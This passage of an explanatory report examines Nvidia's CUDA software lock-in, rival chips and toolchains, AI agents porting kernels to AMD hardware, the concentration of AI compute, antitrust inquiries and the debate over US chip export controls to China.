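Programs that run only on Nvidia's chips give people a reason to buy those chips, and as more are sold, developers have more reason to write programs for them. Huang calls this the "CUDA flywheel". It started with Nvidia's decision to put CUDA on gaming cards, and by 2026 the company counted hundreds of millions of machines that could run CUDA and more than 1,000 libraries.

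Michael Cusumano, a management scholar at MIT, compares this in Communications of the ACM to the loop between Microsoft's operating systems and Intel's chips. More PCs attracted more Windows programs, which in turn sold more PCs. Nvidia, however, owns both the hardware and the software, so it can design each chip together with its libraries. A customer who disliked Intel's prices could buy an AMD processor and keep running the same Windows programs, because AMD also made x86 chips. But no other company sells a GPU that runs compiled CUDA programs in the same way.

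Backward compatibility helps sustain CUDA's advantage because old programs still add to the platform's value. Under NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the company generally maintains compatibility between versions of CUDA but may break it. Old code that still works may not run fast, and Lattner points out that developers rewrite their best kernels for each new generation of Nvidia's hardware.

AMD has had less continuity between chip generations. Its MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the previous MI355X, so AMD has to write and test separate kernels for the two, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The new chip runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's do, which should make CUDA kernels easier to port. But kernels that engineers have just tuned for groups of 64 will need work again.

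### What Nvidia's licence forbids

A developer who has a program's source code can translate it and compile it for another chip. Someone who has only the compiled program needs a translation layer, which is software that converts instructions for Nvidia's GPUs into instructions for another chip. ZLUDA is the best-known example. AMD and Intel each supported it for a time and then dropped it.

Nvidia restricts this second route. Anyone who accepts the CUDA licence agrees not to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the toolkit's output in order to translate it for "a non-NVIDIA platform". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024), Nvidia has had the clause online since 2021 and later added it to the files that come with CUDA 11.6 and newer. The clause is somewhat narrower than the headline, because it covers taking compiled code apart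 and does not mention translation layers by name. It probably applies to people who use Nvidia's toolkit to build such a layer, but it is less clear whether it applies to someone who only installs one.

Another licence term limits the toolkit to applications that run on systems with Nvidia GPUs. But developers keep the rights to their own source code, and Tom's Hardware describes recompiling it for other chips as "perfectly legal". AI laboratories have the source code of their own models, so the licence is a minor obstacle for them. It matters more to people who use commercial CUDA programs and cannot recompile them.

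### OpenCL, ROCm, Triton and TPUs

OpenCL, the earliest broad alternative, appeared in 2009 as an open standard, based on C, for writing programs that run on any company's GPUs. Providing a common language was easier than replacing CUDA's drivers, libraries and tools, which Cusumano notes that programmers who avoid CUDA have to recreate. Nvidia could recover the cost of tuning libraries by selling chips, while a company that tuned libraries for a shared standard would partly have been helping its competitors.

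The companies behind OpenCL also fought among themselves, according to an anonymous commenter on Slashdot's *CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company*. Version 3.0, released in 2020, made the features added since 2011 optional, so developers could not count on every chip having them.

ROCm has got much further. Models that can run on AMD's GPUs make up more than 60 per cent of Meta's production model types, weighted by computing use, and Meta trains on tens of thousands of MI350X chips. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips, but by July 2026 Shan and colleagues saw "a great chance of success" if AMD could solve production problems with its new racks and give its programmers enough GPUs. They report that AMD was close to matching 90 per cent of the automated tests that check the Nvidia version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, but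 lost some of that progress after its managers moved the GPUs that the tests ran on.

Triton, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, lets programmers write kernels in a language based on Python. They describe operations on whole tiles of a matrix, and a compiler works out what each thread should do. The same Triton kernel can run on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but the best settings differ. Nvidia's recent chips have a unit that moves data in the background, so a kernel can usefully load four to seven tiles ahead. AMD's MI350X has no such unit and does best with about two.

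The table shows how much faster a port can get once it works. The kernel times come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last row comes from vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), by engineers at AMD and the company Embedded LLM.

| Work running on an AMD chip | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index-checking kernel, 10 per cent bad indices | 9.0 ms | 2.1 ms | 4.3 times |
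| Attention kernel in Triton, forward pass | 1.47 ms | 0.59 ms | 2.5 times |
| Attention kernel for inputs of varying length, backward pass | 32 ms | 14 ms | 2.3 times |
| MiniMax M3, a language model | 109 tokens a second per GPU | 342 tokens a second per GPU | 3.1 times |

SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports an even larger gain, up to 19-fold in three months on the same chip. The later runs also split the model across two or four GPUs instead of eight, so faster kernels may explain only part of the gain. Still, a customer who tried the model on AMD in its first week would have seen a small fraction of what the hardware could do.

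Google's TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip built specifically for neural networks, and it has no equivalent of HIP. Researchers instead write the model in a framework such as JAX, and Google's XLA compiler translates the whole program for either a TPU or a GPU. XLA can also compile PyTorch models. A model made of standard operations may need few changes, but developers have to rewrite each custom CUDA kernel, for instance in Pallas, Google's kernel language. In late 2023 Cusumano wrote that TPUs with JAX reportedly outperformed Nvidia's systems in some applications, but that they had limited software and required Google's cloud. Zhang and colleagues expect their tuning methods to transfer to TPUs with modest effort. So far they have shown that the methods transfer to Meta's own chip, where the change that fixed the index-checking kernel made similar kernels about ten times as fast.

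### Do AI agents make porting cheap?

If lock-in is largely a matter of specialist labour, AI that can do that labour should weaken it. Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said in July 2026 that he hardly discusses CUDA with customers any more, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026). He argued that customers work in frameworks well above CUDA and that AI agents now tune their models for AMD's chips. Dieckman has a commercial interest in making this case, but some of his customers have results to support it.

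In June 2025, *HPCTransCompile* described the use of language models to translate fast CUDA code as "underexplored". In 2026 Meta's agents compiled translated kernels and used the error messages to correct them until the code built. When AMD had no equivalent of a specialised CUDA library, the agents wrote a substitute. Other agents tuned the kernels. One found that threads were competing to update the same numbers, and rewrote the kernel so that each group of threads added up its results first. The AMD chip had taken twice as long as Nvidia's, but after the change it was faster (third row of the table). The agents were tried on dozens of production kernels and succeeded on more than 80 per cent, in about a tenth of the usual development time.

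Anthropic has used its Claude models to get software running on AMD chips. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get one language model's prompt processing running on AMD's MI355X, compared with up to 12 months previously, and wrote almost all the kernels. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* describes how a single Anthropic engineer connected Claude to a rack of these chips and told it to get the machine running. The test was part of Anthropic's evaluation before it agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of newer AMD chips, a deal AMD announced in July 2026.

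Results on standard problems look less impressive, though the tests used older models. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), GPT-5, a model from 2025, wrote HIP kernels from PyTorch code, and 75.5 per cent of them compiled but only 24 per cent gave correct results. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on AMD kernels gave correct results 34 per cent of the time. None of the models solved the hardest group of Triton problems. Typical errors included bad tile sizes and threads that failed to wait for one another.

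Part of the gap between this and Meta's 80 per cent comes from differences in the tasks. When GPT-5 only had to improve a working HIP kernel, 87 per cent of its results were correct. Meta's agents also usually started with working code, and they had measurements from real jobs and a collection of experts' solutions. Agents that can test their work and draw on such a collection are much more useful than a model that writes a kernel from scratch.

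Buck, by contrast, told Computer Weekly that AI coding is "actually accelerating CUDA adoption", because agents also write and improve code for Nvidia's chips and help researchers use its libraries. There is good evidence that they do. In *LLM4LLM* (2026), AI-written kernels for two Nvidia chips passed 99 to 100 per cent of the problems in a standard test. On average (geometric mean), they ran 2.6 to 2.7 times as fast as PyTorch's default mode, which runs operations one by one. But the kernels were written in Triton, so their source code is easier to move to AMD chips than CUDA code.

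Buck's observation is compatible with weaker lock-in, because agents can increase the amount of CUDA code and still make each piece of it easier to move. Nvidia would then keep its customers only as long as its chips were worth the price. However, agents could also favour Nvidia, because they need GPUs to test their code and one engineer may now run dozens of agents at once. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's programmers have less than a tenth of the stable GPU capacity that Nvidia's have. AMD's advantage is that its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so agents can read and change them.

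### Lock-in or a better product

Customers are locked in to CUDA only when the cost of moving keeps them from choosing another chip. Some may stay because they prefer Nvidia's chips. Caffe's developers adopted cuDNN because it was faster and saved them work, and a new company with no CUDA code might choose Nvidia for the same reasons. Nvidia's continued tuning also makes its chips more valuable after they are sold, as its work on DeepSeek-R1 did.

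Large buyers can recover the cost of porting software more easily than small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that porting and tuning a model costs $5 million and that a rival's chips are 20 per cent cheaper for the same performance. Moving saves money if the buyer would otherwise spend more than $25 million on Nvidia chips. A company spending $1 billion would save $200 million on chips, forty times the cost of the port. A university laboratory spending $500,000 would save only $100,000, far less than the port would cost. If AI agents reduced the cost of the port to $500,000, the threshold would fall to $2.5 million, which would make moving worthwhile for many mid-sized companies but still not for the university.

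Large laboratories have also long had their own kernel engineers. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) describes code from Facebook, now Meta, that beat Nvidia's cuDNN on a wide range of convolutions only months after cuDNN's release, although this code also ran on Nvidia's GPUs. Meta's paper on the move to AMD has 58 authors. A small team cannot assemble such a group, but it can use the results, because Meta and AMD added their improvements to the public versions of PyTorch, Triton and ROCm. A small team whose model uses only standard operations may now find moving fairly easy. Moving is harder if the model depends on an unusual CUDA library or a custom kernel that no large company needs.

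## How concentrated is AI compute, and how much of that is due to CUDA?

Nvidia's chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five biggest designers had delivered about 20 million AI chips by the last quarter of 2025. Roughly half were Nvidia's, but these provided more than 66 per cent of the capacity in use because they were faster on average than rival chips.

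### What the market shares measure

To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy, since it compares theoretical peak speeds and ignores how well a chip's software works. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The Nvidia estimates are the most certain because the company reports its revenue from these chips.

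Some estimates are higher. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 per cent, and *Examining the Source of Nvidia's Power in the AI Industry* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes an analyst's range of 70 to 95 per cent. Chris Miller has said that Nvidia sold 90 per cent of the GPUs used for AI training, but that figure is dated and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which now make up much of the competition.

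Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 alone. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total. Google had 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon 5 per cent each, and Huawei 3 per cent. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. These shares give about 4,800, and US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

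Google's shipments have grown quickly since then. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. On that trend, total shipments would have grown from 4.5 million to about 9 million H100-equivalents over the same period, and Google's share would still be about 22 per cent.

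Nvidia's share of the money spent on AI chips is probably higher than its share of computing capacity. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93 per cent of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so customers paid on average about four times what the products cost to make, whereas Google gets its own TPUs at a much lower markup.

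### Factories, owners and users

Other parts of the industry are at least as concentrated as chip design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. CUDA cannot explain this concentration, because Google's TPUs need the same factories and memory as Nvidia's GPUs.

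Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the median estimates for five leading developers in December 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, with OpenAI at 1.7 million and Google DeepMind at 1.6 million. That is a little under a third of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million.

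### Orders for rival chips

The largest AI laboratories have placed huge orders for chips that do not run CUDA. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic was the customer behind a $10 billion order for TPUs. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to use another 5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By September Broadcom expected to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of chips in the next year and another 10 gigawatts the year after, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. For comparison, OpenAI's entire computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

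Anthropic also runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and both are having Broadcom build chips to their own designs. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts by 2029, of which 1.3 gigawatts is contractually committed for 2027. Meta expects to install 3 gigawatts of its custom chips by the end of 2028.

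Most of these chips do not exist yet, and the schedules depend on factories, electricity and financing. The orders are also limited evidence about CUDA, because AI companies have wanted more chips than they could get, and a laboratory may buy TPUs because Nvidia has sold out. Still, a laboratory would not order gigawatts of hardware unless it expected to be able to program it.

### CUDA and the other causes

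Nvidia's lead would be hard to explain if buyers cared only about peak speed per dollar. The table uses estimates for the third quarter of 2024 from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Chip | Price | Speed in H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent | Chips shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 | 791,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 | 274,000 |
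| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 | 94,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 | 40,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | $15,000 | 0.35 | $42,000 | 100,000 |

The TPU price is what Google pays Broadcom, excluding Google's own design costs, so it is not a market price. Compared with AMD's market price, H100 buyers paid 2.6 times as much for each unit of peak speed, yet they bought eight times as many chips. Unless AMD had run out, they must have put a high value on things that peak speed doesn't measure.

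Software is one reason for the 2.6-fold gap. Meta's engineers sped up training on a later AMD chip by as much as 1.5 times through tuning. A customer without such engineers might forgo about that much speed, which would explain a good part of the gap but not all of it.

Networking is another of Nvidia's advantages. A large model runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and Nvidia sells the cables and switches as well as the GPUs. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, networking brought in about $20 billion of Nvidia's $131 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's most popular system joins 72 GPUs in one rack. This has been an advantage over AMD, which has had trouble producing its own racks. It is less of an advantage over Google, which can connect 9,216 TPUs in a single system, according to Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*.

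Access to manufacturing may matter most in the short run. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is about thirteen times the cost of everything Nvidia sold that quarter. Epoch thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Even if a perfect CUDA translator appeared tomorrow, customers could not switch quickly, because rivals would need factory capacity and memory that Nvidia has already reserved.

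Nvidia also invests in its customers. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. AMD made a similar deal a few weeks later, giving OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD. Such deals can secure orders, but Nvidia was dominant well before it could afford them.

These causes are hard to separate from CUDA because CUDA helped produce them. Researchers chose Nvidia's chips after AlexNet largely because the software was available, and the resulting profits paid for better chips, the networking business and the reserved factory capacity. Kirkwood therefore has good grounds for treating CUDA as central to Nvidia's rise. It is much less clear that CUDA keeps Nvidia's largest customers today. Kirkwood wrote in December 2025 that Triton had long worked only with Nvidia's GPUs, but by 2026 Meta was using it on AMD's.

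### TPUs as a test

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so a company can build a leading AI model without CUDA. Google also held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes this to its TPUs, so CUDA isn't indispensable for amassing compute either.

Google is unusual, however, because it designs the chip, the compiler and the models, and it started early enough to have little CUDA code to replace. Anthropic is a better test of how much CUDA matters, because it buys its computing from others and uses Nvidia's GPUs, TPUs and Trainium side by side. It does so largely to save money. SemiAnalysis estimates that the total cost of TPUs for Anthropic is about 30 per cent below that of buying Nvidia's GB200 systems (reposted in Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*).

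At this scale, the savings from cheaper hardware far exceed the cost of porting software from CUDA. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it moved a fifth of that to hardware that was 30 per cent cheaper, it would save $3 billion a year, enough to employ 3,000 engineers at $1 million each. The gigawatt orders suggest that buyers of this size often decide the savings justify leaving CUDA.

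Smaller buyers are in a different position. Verdict notes that TPUs are available mainly through Google's own cloud and businesses typically prefer GPUs when they need flexibility. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips mentioned in academic papers and finds Nvidia still the default. Mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled in a year, but only to 472, fewer than for Apple's computers. Even Google rents out Nvidia's newest systems alongside its TPUs, presumably because its cloud customers ask for them.

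Nvidia's sales fit this division, because they are growing more slowly among the customers that have chips of their own. Its revenue from AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew by 195 per cent in the year to October 2026, to $47.5 billion. Revenue from the largest cloud companies was $60.1 billion, up by about 70 per cent, judging by the company's totals. The comparison is imperfect, because specialised AI clouds rent many of their chips to the big laboratories.

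### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities have looked at both CUDA and bundling, the practice of tying the sale of one product to another. The French authority addressed CUDA most directly. It raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and in a June 2024 opinion on generative AI it expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the authority was preparing charges.

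Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Department of Justice was investigating whether Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised customers who also bought rival chips. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena. The European Commission questioned other companies about bundling in 2024, while it reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among users. It approved the deal that December without conditions.

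China's case concerns networking more than CUDA. In 2020 its regulator allowed Nvidia to buy the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia did not force Chinese customers to buy the two companies' products together. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Because this happened during a trade dispute over chips, it is hard to tell how far competition was the real concern.

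None of these steps established that CUDA itself breaks competition law. Companies are generally allowed to write software that works only with their own products, so a case would probably need evidence of other conduct, such as punishing customers who buy from competitors. Kirkwood worries that governments will be reluctant to pursue a company whose help they want in building data centres. Nvidia's 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, gives regulators a new deal to examine.

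### Concentration as a help and a danger

Concentration makes AI easier to govern in one respect. To find out who is training very large models, or to stop them, a government can deal with a few chip designers and cloud companies instead of thousands of users. Several governments already impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the United States restricts exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

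The concentration of AI compute does not depend much on CUDA. If the big AI laboratories moved half their work to TPUs and Trainium, Nvidia would become a weaker point of control, but TSMC, ASML and the five companies that own most of the hardware would remain. Even strong controls can be evaded. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute.

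The dangers also differ by level. Nvidia's pricing power raises the cost of computing for everyone who cannot switch, including university and safety researchers. A serious flaw in its chips or drivers could affect two-thirds of the world's capacity at once, and a war or earthquake in Taiwan would cut off new supplies of nearly every brand. Nvidia's management is another shared risk. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after President Trump said that the FBI was investigating his ties to a suspected Chinese spy. He had returned to Nvidia by 1 December, according to Martin's *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (2026).

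### CUDA in the export-control debate

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had made for China, and partly loosened them later that year. Huang argues that selling to China keeps its developers on American software. If they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, he says, they will write for Huawei's, and Huawei will gain the kind of installed base that made CUDA successful. Opponents answer that the chips' capability matters more than the software, because Chinese laboratories could immediately use them to train better models.

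Huang has a commercial interest, since chips made for China brought in about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip sales while it could legally sell them. But there is evidence that software matters to Chinese buyers. Epoch estimates that they bought about 637,000 H20s and 338,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in the first three quarters of 2024, although the common Ascend 910B had more than twice the H20's peak speed and cost only a quarter more. Software may not be the only reason. The H20 also had faster memory, which helps in running language models, and Huawei could make only a limited number of chips.

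AI laboratories have had a similar experience with training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. Experts could use Huawei's software, however. Huawei's own researchers trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion weights, on about 8,000 Ascend chips that year.

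All this supports Huang's premise that Chinese developers would rather use CUDA, but his conclusion also requires that Huawei can supply the developers who leave CUDA. Huawei has so far struggled to do so. US controls cut it off from TSMC and restrict its access to high-bandwidth memory, and it shipped only about 3 per cent of the world's new AI capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence of significant Ascend sales outside China, so a Chinese rival to CUDA had not begun to spread abroad on any scale.

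Opponents of sales therefore have the better case in the short run, since extra chips would add capacity that China cannot yet make for itself. Huang is warning about the longer run, when Huawei could be making more chips and Chinese programmers would already know Huawei's software. But the same AI agents that help Meta and Anthropic move code to AMD's chips could help Chinese laboratories move their code to Huawei's chips. The easier it becomes to move code, the less lasting influence the United States gains by keeping Chinese developers on CUDA.
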